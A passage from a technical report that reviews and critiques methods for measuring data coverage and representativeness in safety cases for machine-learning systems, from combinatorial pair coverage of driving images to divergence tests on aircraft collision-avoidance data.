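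The experts give each value a weight, and multiplying the weights in a combination gives the number of images it needs. Suppose they choose 1 for clear weather, 2 for rain and 3 for fog, and 1 for day and 3 for night. A clear day then needs one image and a foggy night needs nine. The total for all pairs of weather and time is (1 + 2 + 3) × (1 + 3) = 24 images. Images beyond the number a combination needs don't count, so the second image of a clear day in the table above adds nothing. The nine images in the table include every pair but supply only 8 of the required 24, or 33 percent.

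Experts can also add rules that exclude impossible combinations of conditions. A pair of conditions is then valid if at least one full scenario contains it and breaks no rule. A program can check each pair separately. Counting the valid full scenarios is much harder, because the rules interact and there is no known efficient way to count the scenarios that satisfy them all.

To choose the next scenario, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka turn the question into a 0–1 integer program, an optimisation problem in which every variable is 0 or 1. Each value has a variable *x*, which is 1 if the new scenario has that value, and exactly one value per parameter may be 1. Each pair that still needs images has a variable *y*. For fog at night, the program includes the constraint

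0 ≤ *x*(fog) + *x*(night) − 2*y* ≤ 1.

*y* must be 1 if both values are chosen and 0 otherwise. The solver then finds the scenario with the largest sum of *y*s, which fills the most gaps. A rule such as "no sunshine at night" is added as the constraint *x*(sunny) + *x*(night) ≤ 1. This method finds the best single scenario to add, but repeating it does not always produce the smallest possible test set.

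Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka tested this method on data for a network that detects the car in front. They used six parameters, including the weather, the number of lanes and whether another car was approaching. Starting from five images, the program selected six more scenarios, and a driving simulator generated an image of each. The eleven images covered every feasible pair. The parameters allow 72 feasible full combinations, so eleven images can cover at most about 15 percent of them. The experiment shows that the method can fill gaps with few additional images, but they don't report whether the new images revealed errors in a detector.

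*nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes a larger toolbox that includes this method. Audi has used a proprietary version of the toolbox on a component for automated motorway driving. The paper sets out a safety argument as a diagram of goals and the evidence for each. The top goal is that the network functions correctly, assuming that the hardware and software have no faults. Below it are goals for data preparation, training, testing and operation. Data preparation has two goals, that the labels are correct and that the data cover all operating scenarios. The evidence for the second is k-projection coverage and the program that suggests new scenarios.

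One example describes six photographs of a German motorway by weather, time of day, lane, curvature and road surface. The photographs cover 6 of 72 full combinations, or 8 percent, but 32 of 57 pairs of conditions, or 56 percent. The program suggests adding an image of a cloudy night in the inner lane, on a right-hand bend with a dry surface, which would cover seven more pairs and raise pair coverage to 68 percent.

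Even 100 percent pairwise coverage would not establish the goal as written, because the data can include every pair of conditions without including every scenario. Cheng and colleagues call the result "a relative form of completeness". A developer who uses it in a safety case also needs to argue that combinations of three or more conditions can be left out, based on how this particular network fails.

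### Pairs of emotions

The same method works for text if someone can name the conditions. In *Effective Black Box Testing of Sentiment Analysis Classification Networks*, Karbasizadeh, Faghih and Golshanrad (2024) tested a network that identifies the emotion in a tweet. Their parameters are the emotions carried by a sentence's verb, adjective, adverb and noun. Each can be joy, anger, sadness, fear or surprise, and the noun can also be neutral.

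Sets of 200 existing tweets covered, on average, 62 percent of pairs and 32 percent of triples. The sets lacked sentences with mixed emotions, such as a sad verb with a joyful adverb. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote sentences to fill the gaps, which raised coverage by an average of 14 percent for pairs and 18 percent for triples. The network's accuracy fell from 94 percent on the original tweets to 88 percent with the extra sentences for pairs and 85 percent with those for triples.

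Karbasizadeh and colleagues take the drop as evidence that higher coverage finds more faults. But the new sentences had no labels, so six other sentiment networks voted on the right answer. Those networks are about 93 percent accurate on ordinary tweets, and sentences with mixed emotions are probably harder for them too. For some of the "errors", the tested network may have been right and the vote wrong, or there may be no single right answer. Karbasizadeh and colleagues also acknowledge that the sentences for triples are far from real-life language.

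Their formula also counts pairs that cannot exist. It assumes six values for every parameter, which gives 216 pairs. But by their definition only nouns have six values and the other parameters have five, so only 165 pairs are possible. A test set containing all 165 would score 76 percent.

### Comparing two data sets

Development data and test data can each cover 90 percent of the valid pairs and still lack different ones. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, introduced a way to compare two data sets directly. Set-difference coverage is the share of combinations in one data set that are absent from another:

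difference(A, B) = (combinations in A but not in B) ÷ (combinations in A).

The name is confusing because a high figure means B covers A poorly. The figure is 0 if B contains every combination in A and 1 if it contains none.

Take four training images and three test images:

| Training set | Test set |
|---|---|
| clear, day, motorway | clear, day, motorway |
| clear, night, city street | clear, day, city street |
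| rain, day, city street | rain, night, city street |
| rain, day, motorway | |

The training set contains ten different pairs and the test set contains eight. Only one pair in the test set, rain at night, is absent from the training set, so

difference(test, training) = 1/8 = 12.5%.

Three pairs in the training set are absent from the test set: a clear night, a rainy day, and rain on a motorway. In the other direction, therefore,

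difference(training, test) = 3/10 = 30%.

The 12.5 percent is the share of tested pairs for which the network had no training examples, so those tests check whether it generalises. The 30 percent is a gap in experience coverage, because the team trained the network on those pairs but never tested it on them.

A study of aircraft in satellite images suggests that it matters which of two image sets is used for training and which for testing. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues describe one set of 21,151 images and another of 10,849. The larger set shows Southern California and the smaller one Northern California, as in the case study in *Certification in Operational Environments* (2020). A network trained on the larger set lost accuracy on the smaller one, but a network trained on the smaller set did just as well on the larger one. Most engineers would expect the opposite, since more training data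 usually helps.

Differences in coverage may explain why only one network lost accuracy. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in slides with the same title as the paper by Cody and colleagues, report that the northern images covered 93 percent of the possible combinations and the southern images 83 percent. The network that lost accuracy was trained on the southern images, which lacked 12 percent of the combinations in its northern test set. The other network was trained on the northern images, which lacked only 2 percent of the combinations in its southern test set.

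Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues conclude that set-difference coverage could have predicted the result. The coverage does match the result, but the evidence comes from only one pair of regions, and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of getting the direction right.

### Does set-difference coverage anticipate errors?

Cody and colleagues ran a larger experiment with handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees, with 10,000 images for each angle. They described each image by four parameters: which digit it showed, whether the digit had a closed loop, how dense the ink was, and which of 25 regions the image fell into on a map that another network had learned from the images. Each image therefore contains six pairs of parameter values.

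| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs absent from rotated images | Rotated pairs absent from upright images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% | | |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
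| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

The share of upright pairs that are absent from the rotated images rises steadily as accuracy falls, but the share of rotated pairs that are new to the network does not. The latter is 7 percent both at 15 degrees, where the network is nearly always right, and at 75 degrees, where it is nearly always wrong.

The satellite images showed the reverse. The network that lost accuracy was the one whose test set had more combinations absent from its training set, while only 2 percent of its training combinations were absent from the test set. Predicting errors from set-difference coverage requires knowing which direction to use, and the two studies support different directions.

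The correlation for the digits also depends on the learned map. Cody and colleagues added the map because loops and ink density hardly change when a digit is rotated, and they found no correlation between coverage and error without it. The map makes coverage partly a measure of how far the digits are rotated, and the rotation angle itself would have predicted accuracy just as well.

The results for individual images are more convincing. Cody and colleagues called an image "covered" if all six of its pairs appeared in the upright digits, and "uncovered" otherwise. The network did worse on uncovered images at every angle, so a tester who needs a stress set could reasonably start with them. But none of the four parameters records the angle, and at 90 degrees the network misread about four in five of the covered images, which made up more than two thirds of the total.

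Cody and colleagues also used coverage to compare training sets. They trained one network on 9,000 digits at 15 degrees and another on 12,000 digits spread over 0, 15 and 30 degrees. Both were 99 percent accurate on new digits at 15 degrees. On 30,000 digits at 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the first training set left 1,337 images uncovered and the second left 232. Overall accuracy was about 73 percent for the first network and 85 percent for the second.

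This improvement is hard to attribute to coverage. The second network had a third more training images, and some of them were at 30 degrees, one of the angles in the test. The test at that angle probably included some of the network's training images, because Cody and colleagues had only 10,000 images per angle and tested on 10,000.

The evidence on retraining is mixed too. When Cody and colleagues retrained the upright network for a new angle using only uncovered images, its accuracy did not improve. Adding 50 or 100 uncovered images to a random sample gave a worse result than the random sample alone. Adding images from any region of the map that contained an uncovered image did help. Cody and colleagues suggest that the uncovered images were isolated edge cases that distorted what the network had learned about ordinary ones. Lanus, Lee and Freeman cite a study in which a few images chosen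 by set-difference coverage improved a network more than the same number of random images.

In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) tried to make the measure less dependent on the data set. They used metric learning, which transforms the data so that examples of different classes lie further apart. They applied it to six public data sets, including ones on wine, rice and breast cancer, and divided each dimension of the transformed data into five bins to get named values. They then trained three kinds of classifier, none of them a neural network, and separated the test examples that each classifier got right from those it got wrong. For each group, they measured the share of combinations in the training data that were absent from the group. They reasoned that a bigger gap between the two groups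 meant that coverage was better at anticipating errors.

They compared the transformed data with the original data for pairs, triples and four-way combinations in each data set, making 18 cases in all. Metric learning widened the gap in ten cases, made no significant difference in five and narrowed it in three, all with the rice data. They tried three metric learning methods and counted the best one in each case, which favours a positive result. The methods also learned from all the data, including the correct labels of the test examples, which nobody has for a system in service.

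A more basic problem with the comparison is that the two groups usually differ in size. A small group of examples contains fewer combinations than a large one, so it lacks more of the training combinations, whatever the examples are. A good classifier makes few errors, so its group of errors is small, and the gap appears even if coverage is unrelated to the errors. Cody and Freeman report no correction for this. Their results fit this explanation, since the gap grows with accuracy and nearly vanishes only for a classifier with 48 percent accuracy, whose two groups are almost the same size. The study therefore provides little evidence that coverage predicts errors.

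A better design is to withhold some conditions from the training data on purpose. Lanus, Lee and Freeman did this with RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images of aircraft, to find out which parameters belong on the list. They compared the network's results on conditions it had and had not seen. Landscape type, hour of day and image resolution made a statistically significant difference. Season significantly affected the share of aircraft found but not the share of detections that were correct, and the satellite's viewing angle made no significant difference. A team with a limited budget could use results like these to decide where it needs every combination and where it can accept gaps. Lanus and colleagues have built a tool called CODEX to run such comparisons, and NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* includes CODEX exercises in its training material.

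### How often a combination appears

All the measures so far except weighted k-projection count a combination as covered if it appears once. This makes sense for ordinary software, where a fault that depends on a combination usually shows up the first time a test includes that combination. But a network learns from repetition, and one image of a rainy night among 10,000 will barely affect its weights.

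Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, therefore measured how often each combination appears in the training data and how uneven the counts are. In tests on one public data set with several classical learning algorithms, uneven counts sometimes reduced performance and sometimes improved it. Standard methods for ranking feature importance did not predict the effect, and adding more data did not always remove it. This was a pilot study, but it gives developers a reason not to assume that equal counts are best.

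*What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of coverage that de Gelder and colleagues proposed for collections of driving scenarios. Type I is how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover, and Type II is how much of the recorded driving the scenario categories describe. A team might have recordings of every category on its list, and so have full Type I coverage, while a tenth of its recordings fit no category, which would suggest that the list is too short.

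Braat and colleagues adapted Type I coverage to the training data of a trajectory planner, a network that works out the path a car should take. They described each moment of driving by nine patterns, such as crossing an intersection, entering a roundabout or having a vehicle ahead. Several patterns can apply at once, and each set of patterns that occurs together is an item. If an item appears *c* times in the training data and the engineers want at least *n* examples, then

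coverage = min(*n*, *c*) ÷ *n*.

With *n* = 2,000, an item that appears 500 times scores 0.25, and one that appears 2,000 times or more scores 1.

The training data consisted of 179,144 snapshots from Singapore, taken half a second apart. The car was on a straight road in 116,838 of them and on a roundabout in 287. The counts overstate the variety in the data, because a car that waits at an intersection for a minute adds 120 nearly identical snapshots. About 3 percent of the Singapore snapshots and about 2 percent of the 72,480 from Boston matched none of the nine patterns. In one unmatched snapshot, the car seems to have been in a car park. Type II coverage by these patterns is therefore about 97 percent for Singapore and 98 percent for Boston.

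Braat and colleagues trained the planner on the Singapore data and tested it on Boston. They assumed that complex scenes need more examples, so they multiplied coverage by one minus a complexity score, which depends on things like obstacles and nearby traffic. They call the product "competence". Competence had a correlation of about −0.1 with each of four measures of the planner's error. These correlations are statistically significant and have the expected sign, but each accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in error. The share of paths that ended more than two metres from the correct position was even higher at middle competence scores than at the lowest ones.

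They don't report a correlation for coverage alone, so it is unclear how much coverage contributes. They suggest that the patterns may omit things that affect the planner's performance. One candidate is the side of the road that traffic drives on, which is the left in Singapore and the right in Boston. None of the nine patterns records it.

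## How is coverage measured over continuous quantities?

Weather can be described with a short list of categories, but speed, distance and altitude vary continuously. There are infinitely many speeds between 50 and 51 km/h, so a data set can contain only some of them. Engineers measure coverage of such quantities either by dividing the range into bins and counting the bins that contain data, or by measuring how much of the space the data surround or come close to.

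Suppose an emergency brake must work at speeds from 0 to 100 km/h and at distances from 0 to 100 metres to the car in front. A team records 10,000 moments of ordinary driving. Drivers leave more room at higher speeds, so in this invented data set the distance in metres is always close to the speed in km/h. A plot of one against the other is a narrow diagonal band.

The crudest measure is the share of the range that the data span. It is 100 percent for both quantities here, but two recordings, one at each end, would give the same result. Counting the bins that contain data is stricter. If the team divides speed into ten bins of 10 km/h and distance into ten bins of 10 metres, the data fill every bin of both. But the two sets of bins together form a grid of 100 cells, and the data fill little more than the ten along the diagonal. The empty cells include high speed at short distance, where the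 brake matters most.

Bin width also affects the result. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* divides the altitude difference between two aircraft into steps of 30 feet, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. According to the paper, wide bins can hide dangerous gaps, while narrow ones multiply the number of cells. It recommends narrower bins for quantities with more influence on safety, but its case study keeps the widths constant for simplicity.

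### Crowded boxes and empty boxes

Fixed bins have arbitrary edges, and two nearly identical samples can land on either side of one. An engineer can instead draw a box around each sample and count the other samples inside it. This requires scaling every quantity to run from 0 to 1. If *n* samples were spread evenly over *d* quantities, a box that contained *x* of them on average would have sides of length

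*l* = (*x*/*n*)^(1/*d*).

With 10,000 samples and *x* = 10, the sides of a box are 0.03 for two quantities, so the samples in it are alike. For ten quantities the sides are 0.5, so each box spans half the range of every quantity and the samples in it may have little in common.

The counts show how unevenly the data fill the space. One rule of thumb is to divide the 99th percentile of the counts by the 1st. A ratio below 100 is usually reasonable, and one above 1,000 needs a special justification. If a box contains only its own sample, that sample is an outlier, which may be a rare condition worth keeping or a recording error.

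Boxes around samples can't locate empty regions, so a program searches for them by growing an empty box from a random point until samples block it on every side. It repeats this from many starting points and keeps the largest box. A classic data set of 150 irises, with four measurements per flower, has an empty box that takes up about a third of the space and corresponds to flowers whose petals are narrow but not short. A botanist can judge whether such flowers exist, just as a traffic engineer can judge whether cars ever drive fast and close together.

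These boxes have sides parallel to the axes, so a slanted gap breaks up into several smaller boxes and looks less serious than it is. Scaling can also hide a gap. If the engineer scales speed by the slowest and fastest recordings instead of the ODD limits, and no recording exceeds 80 km/h, speeds above 80 km/h lie outside the space and no empty box will include them.

### Hulls, spheres and densities

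The convex hull of a data set is the smallest convex shape that contains every sample. In two dimensions, it is the outline of a rubber band stretched around the points. *Predicting Critical Heat Flux with Uncertainty Quantification and Domain Generalization* (2024) uses it to divide the test data for models that predict critical heat flux, the point at which boiling water stops cooling a hot surface effectively. Of 2,458 test points, 2,307 fell inside the hull of the training data and 151 outside. Errors on those 151 points give some idea of how well the models extrapolate.

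*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) measures coverage as the hull's area divided by the area of the region of interest. For the emergency brake, the hull of the diagonal band is a thin sliver, which describes the data fairly. But if the team added one recording in each of the two empty corners, the hull would span the whole square and coverage would rise to 100 percent. Later recordings could not change the figure, even if they filled gaps. The hull therefore has to be used alongside other measures. The paper describes the radius of the largest empty ball as a common measure of unfilled space. It also divides the hull into cells, one around each sample, and calculates how much their areas vary.

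A hull can also be far too small. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that, with two or more quantities, the hull of any finite sample contains almost none of the probability for some distributions, even though the full range of inputs is convex. Suppose 99 percent of inputs lie on a circle and the rest lie inside it. The hull of any sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so nearly every new input on the circle falls outside the hull. Compass headings also lie on a circle when a program stores each one as a pair of coordinates.

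Stefani and colleagues summarise a 2024 comparison of several geometric measures for aviation by Hirschle, Kirov and colleagues. The comparison included the hull, which becomes hard to compute with many quantities, and a measure that adds up the volumes of spheres drawn around each sample. With the spheres, samples that fill interior gaps add to the total, but the result depends heavily on the radius. For 100 samples in a square with sides of length 1, the total is 3 percent of the square's area with a radius of 0.01 and 314 percent with a radius of 0.1. The total can exceed 100 percent because spheres can overlap and extend past the edge.

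The radius can also adapt to the data. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (2026), which compares synthetic data sets with benchmark tasks, sets each radius to the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour. Spheres are then small where data are dense and large around isolated samples. A single isolated sample can therefore account for the coverage of a wide region, which is a poor property for a safety case.

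A variant compares a synthetic data set with a real one by counting a real sample as covered if at least one synthetic sample lies within its sphere. According to *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025), a few synthetic samples can cover a dense region because each lies in many spheres. A team that checked its simulated data against real recordings in this way could get a high score from very few simulations of the most common conditions.

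Hirschle and colleagues favoured kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every sample and adds the bumps together. The total is high where samples are crowded and low where they are scarce, so engineers can see where to collect more. Stefani and colleagues report that kernel density estimation scaled better than the hull and the spheres. Engineers must still choose the bump width, and wide bumps can hide a narrow gap. The density also doesn't indicate how much data a region should have.

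### Drawing the operating conditions around the data

All these measures assume that the ODD is already defined. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) instead derive the ODD from recorded data. They argue that experts can often state the range of each parameter but struggle to describe how the parameters depend on one another, particularly where weather is involved. A convex hull would not solve this problem, since it may enclose conditions outside the true ODD.

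Their method places a bell-shaped function on each sample, with a value of 1 at the sample that falls towards 0 with distance. The distances to neighbouring samples determine the width of each bell. For any condition *x*, the method combines the values *α*₁(*x*), *α*₂(*x*) and so on into one "affinity":

*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*)) × (1 − *α*₂(*x*)) × …

If two samples contribute 0.5 and 0.4, for example, the affinity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. A condition belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. The engineers calibrate this threshold using held-out samples and a stated limit on how many valid conditions they are willing to exclude. If they also have samples known to lie outside the ODD, the program shrinks the bells nearest to those samples until it excludes them all. The same data, in any order, always produce the same ODD, which makes the result easier to audit.

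Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic problems and on aviation data. It could be useful for a monitor that warns when a system leaves familiar conditions, but using it to measure coverage is circular. If the team recorded only ordinary driving, the derived ODD would follow the diagonal band, the data would cover nearly all of it, and high speed at short distance would no longer count as a gap. Somebody still has to check the derived ODD against the conditions the vehicle will meet.

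### Comparing the data with a target

A test of representativeness compares the share of data in each bin with a target share, which has to come from outside knowledge of the conditions of use. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP Consortium, 2024), the final report of an EASA research project, describes trials of various methods on aviation data, including inputs to a collision-avoidance system for drones. The consortium found almost no tools designed to assess completeness or representativeness, and no method that could be used alone.

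Bin coverage can be 100 percent even when the data are far from the target distribution. For example, if one quantity has four bins and the target is uniform, each bin should contain 25 percent of the data. If the actual shares are 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent, bin coverage is still 100 percent because every bin contains some data.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the mismatch between a target *P* and data *Q*:

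*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*ᵢ ln(*P*ᵢ/*Q*ᵢ).

It is 0 if the two match exactly. In the example,

*D* = 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.97) + 3 × 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.01) ≈ −0.34 + 2.41 ≈ 2.08.

The direction of the divergence matters, since swapping target and data gives only 1.22. Stefani and colleagues use the divergence of the target from the data, as here, because it rises sharply when bins that should contain data have hardly any. An empty bin would make the divergence infinite, so they replace its share with one in a million. That number is arbitrary and affects the result. An empty bin with a 25 percent target adds 3.1 to the divergence, but would add 4.8 if the number were one in a billion.

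The chi-squared test works with counts. For *n* samples, with *O*ᵢ of them in bin *i*, the statistic is

χ² = Σ (*O*ᵢ − *nP*ᵢ)² ÷ *nP*ᵢ.

The test rejects the hypothesis that the data follow the target if chance alone would rarely produce so large a value. For four bins and the usual 5 percent significance level, the limit is 7.81. With 100 samples, the shares in the example give a value of 276, so the test clearly rejects the hypothesis.

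Passing the test is weak evidence when the data set is small. Twenty samples with counts of 8, 4, 4 and 4 give a value of 2.4 and pass, although the first bin has twice as many samples as any other. A large data set can fail even when its shares are close enough to the target for almost any purpose. With 10,000 samples, shares of 26, 25, 25 and 24 percent give a value of 8.0 and fail.

EASA and Collins Aerospace ran into the first problem in a joint project called ForMuLA. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the project's network, which estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for maintenance on the ground. According to Stefani and colleagues, the project's engineers assessed representativeness by comparing the durations of individual flight phases with normal distributions specified in the ODD, mainly using the chi-squared test. The ForMuLA team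 reported that the test could reject data that looked like a good match, that its result could change with the significance level, and that it was less reliable when a limited data set left bins sparse or empty.

To assess completeness, the ForMuLA team divided the ODD into combinations of mission pattern and operating environment and judged by eye whether each had enough examples. This is feasible with short lists of patterns and environments, but it produces no number that a second engineer could check.

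Cramér's V is meant to remove the effect of sample size. For this kind of comparison, Stefani and colleagues define it as

V = √(χ²/*n*).

The standard deviation of the shares divided by their mean is 1.66 when the samples are split into shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent, and 0.03 when they are split into shares of 26, 25, 25 and 24 percent. These values do not depend on the number of samples.

### Two networks for avoiding collisions

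In August 2026, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) applied these measures to data from two experimental collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. One advises the pilot to climb or descend, and the other advises turns. The 1.97 million rows of data came from earlier simulations of encounters with a second aircraft, the intruder, and had not been collected with coverage in mind. Each encounter had a random trajectory that began about 55 seconds before the closest approach, and about 25 seconds later the simulated aircraft automatically carried out the network's advice.

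Their procedure for choosing a target distribution starts with real operational data. If there are none, the next options are, in order, reference simulations, a physically motivated assumption such as a uniform distribution, and expert knowledge or existing standards. The team had no suitable real data, so they relied on expert judgement and engineering assumptions. They chose normal distributions for relative altitude and the aircraft's own vertical rate, because extreme values should be rarer, and uniform distributions for everything else.

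They first tried the chi-squared test on the vertical network's time to closest approach, which should be nearly uniform because the simulator records at a fixed rate while the time counts down. The test rejected uniformity at every number of bins they tried. With so many rows, even tiny deviations are statistically significant. The test also requires the rows to be independent, and they probably are not, since many come from the same encounter. They therefore dropped the test and kept the divergence and Cramér's V.

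Stefani and colleagues proposed their own thresholds for both measures:

| Rating | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

A parameter counts as representative if every bin contains at least one sample and both measures are within a tolerance, for example "Good" or better. A parameter with any empty bin fails, even if both measures are within tolerance.

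The next table gives the results for all eight varying inputs. The last column, added for this report, is the study's reported V multiplied by the square root of the number of bins minus one, for reasons explained below.

| Input | Bins filled | Divergence | Reported V | Rescaled V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical: relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.04 | 0.168 | 1.67 |
| Vertical: own vertical rate | 64.35% | 1.55 | 0.236 | 2.35 |
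| Vertical: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Horizontal: distance to intruder | 100% | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.21 |
| Horizontal: bearing | 99.41% | 1.12 | 0.278 | 2.77 |
| Horizontal: relative heading | 95.29% | 1.16 | 0.556 | 5.54 |
| Horizontal: intruder speed | 100% | 0.044 | 0.020 | 0.09 |
| Horizontal: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.06 |

Relative altitude shows most clearly how coverage and representativeness differ. The data span 93 percent of the permitted range and fill nearly 90 percent of the bins, but the divergence of 1.04 clearly fails. Most of the rows lie within 500 feet of the aircraft's own altitude, whereas the target distribution extends from 2,800 feet below it to 2,800 feet above.

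The data may not be at fault. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that real encounters cluster at small altitude differences, so a target based on records of real traffic might be much closer to the data. The "Excellent" ratings for time to closest approach also depend on the choice of target. That target describes how the simulator records data, so almost any set of encounters would fit it. The assessment also ignores rows outside the ODD. For the vertical network, the recorded times span almost four times the permitted 40 seconds, and the plotted density implies that fewer than half the rows lie within that limit.

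### Do the reported V values fit the formula?

For relative altitude, the reported V of 0.168 counts as "Good", but the divergence counts as "Fail". Stefani and colleagues attribute such disagreements to empty bins, which inflate the divergence. Empty bins cannot be the main reason for the disagreement on bearing, where more than 99 percent of the bins are filled. With a uniform target over 100 bins, one empty bin adds only about 0.09 to the divergence, and the reported divergence is 1.12.

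The total variation distance is the share of the data that would have to move to other bins to match the target, and it can't exceed half of V. If V is 0.168, at most 8.4 percent of the altitude data would have to move, which doesn't fit the description of a sharp peak in the data and a broad target. It doesn't fit the reported divergence either, because with 1.97 million rows and a floor of one in a million for empty bins, a V of 0.168 allows a divergence of at most about 0.4 for any target.

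A likely explanation is that the software also divided χ² by the number of bins minus one before taking the square root. Stefani and colleagues' formula does not include this step, but in their discussion they describe V as normalised by sample size and "degrees of freedom", which for this test is the number of bins minus one. With 100 bins, this would make the reported values too small by a factor of √99, or about 10.

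The rescaling can be checked on the parameters that fit their targets well, because for small deviations the divergence should be about V²/2. For distance to the intruder, the reported V of 0.021 gives a divergence of 0.0002, while the rescaled V of 0.21 gives 0.022, close to the 0.024 that the study reports. The horizontal network's time to closest approach also matches after rescaling. Intruder speed does not match either way, so rescaling may not be the full explanation. The bin coverage figures for bearing and relative heading also don't fit 100 bins, which can only give whole percentages. They would fit 170 bins, with 169 and 162 filled respectively.

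If the rescaling is right, the "Good" rating for altitude is an error, and altitude fails on V as well as on the divergence. Altitude fails overall either way, because its empty bins are enough to fail it. The rescaling matters more for distance to the intruder, which drops from "Excellent" to "Moderate" and would no longer meet a requirement of "Good" or better. It also weakens the study's case for using both measures, since much of that case depends on disagreements between them that disappear after rescaling.

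Rescaling exposes another problem with the thresholds for V. They come from conventions for V without the extra division, and they are much stricter than the divergence thresholds. A V of 0.40 fails, but for small deviations it corresponds to a divergence of about 0.08, which is rated "Good". A developer who uses both scales will have to reconcile them first.

Stefani and colleagues propose requiring more than one sample per bin, setting stricter thresholds for parameters that matter more to safety, deriving targets from operational data, and using measures better suited to ordered quantities. The last change would address a weakness of both current measures, which ignore the order of the bins. Mistakenly placing one altitude bin's data in the next bin would change V and the divergence as much as placing them in a bin 2,000 feet away, provided the two receiving bins had the same target and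 data shares.

### One quantity at a time or all together

The horizontal network's data fill between 95 and 100 percent of the bins for every one of its five varying inputs. Those figures treat each input separately. At the study's stated bin counts, which are 100 for four inputs and 20 for intruder speed, the joint grid has

100⁴ × 20 = 2 × 10⁹ cells.

Even if each of the 1.97 million rows fell in a different cell, the data would fill at most 0.1 percent of the cells. Covering pairs of bins is much more realistic, because there are only 68,000 pairs.

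*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* measured joint coverage directly for the vertical network, on a data set of the same size. It divided relative altitude into 100 bins, the aircraft's own vertical rate into 32 and time to closest approach into 60, which gives 192,000 cells. The data filled 6,455 of these, or 3.4 percent. Each filled cell contained about 300 rows on average, so most of the simulations repeated conditions that others had already covered.

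The paper then removed some cells as irrelevant to safety. Some altitude differences are too large to close in the time left. At 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft can climb or descend about 530 feet in ten seconds, so with ten seconds left and a danger zone of 100 feet, only differences up to about 630 feet matter. The paper also excluded encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 cells, of which the data filled 2,001, or 2.6 percent. The percentage fell, but the number of cells still to fill also fell, from about 185,500 to 74,400. The program lists all the unfilled cells, and engineers can turn each one into a new simulation.

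The first exclusion is based on the physical limits of the aircraft. The second is harder to defend, because it assumes that the aircraft will keep moving apart. A faulty network could tell a pilot who is safely descending away from an intruder to climb back towards it, and a test set without such encounters would not reveal the fault.

The paper kept the grid to 192,000 cells by assigning a single bin to each of two network inputs, the intruder's vertical rate and the network's own previous advice. It did so partly because the intruder flew level in every simulation. With 32 bins for vertical rate and 9 values for previous advice, the full grid would have 55.3 million cells. The same data would fill at most 0.1 percent of them, and none of the filled cells would represent a climbing or descending intruder.

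## How is coverage measured for images and other inputs that resist description?

A camera image is a grid of brightness values, and any list of conditions used to describe it leaves out most of its content. Labels for weather, time of day and road type do not record a pedestrian's clothes and posture, or a van that hides half of the crossing. Engineers could add parameters for these, but someone would have to think of each one and label every image with it.

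Coverage can be measured over pixel values without labelling the images, but random static then scores higher than photographs. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and each pair can take 256² = 65,536 combinations of brightness, which gives about 20 billion combinations in total. A tester could cover about 95 percent of them with 200,000 images of random static. The same number of photographs would cover far fewer, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. Measuring coverage over pixels also counts near-identical images of the same scene as different inputs. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, conclude that pixel-level coverage is too fine to be meaningful.

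A better space would have one dimension for each thing that varies in the images. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) illustrates this with dSprites, an artificial collection of white shapes on a black background. Each image has 4,096 pixels, but five numbers determine all of them: the shape, its size, its rotation and its two coordinates. Nobody has such a list for photographs of roads, so both groups train a neural network to find a substitute.

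### How a variational autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the image from that list. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between the original and the rebuilt image, so it needs no labels. A list of five numbers cannot store 4,096 pixels individually, so the encoder has to keep whatever helps most in rebuilding the image, such as an object's position and size. The list is the image's coordinates in a latent space, a space of few dimensions learned from data.

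A plain autoencoder can scatter the images over this space in any pattern, leaving gaps where the decoder produces nonsense. An engineer would have no good way to divide such a space into items. A variational autoencoder (VAE) solves this problem with two changes.

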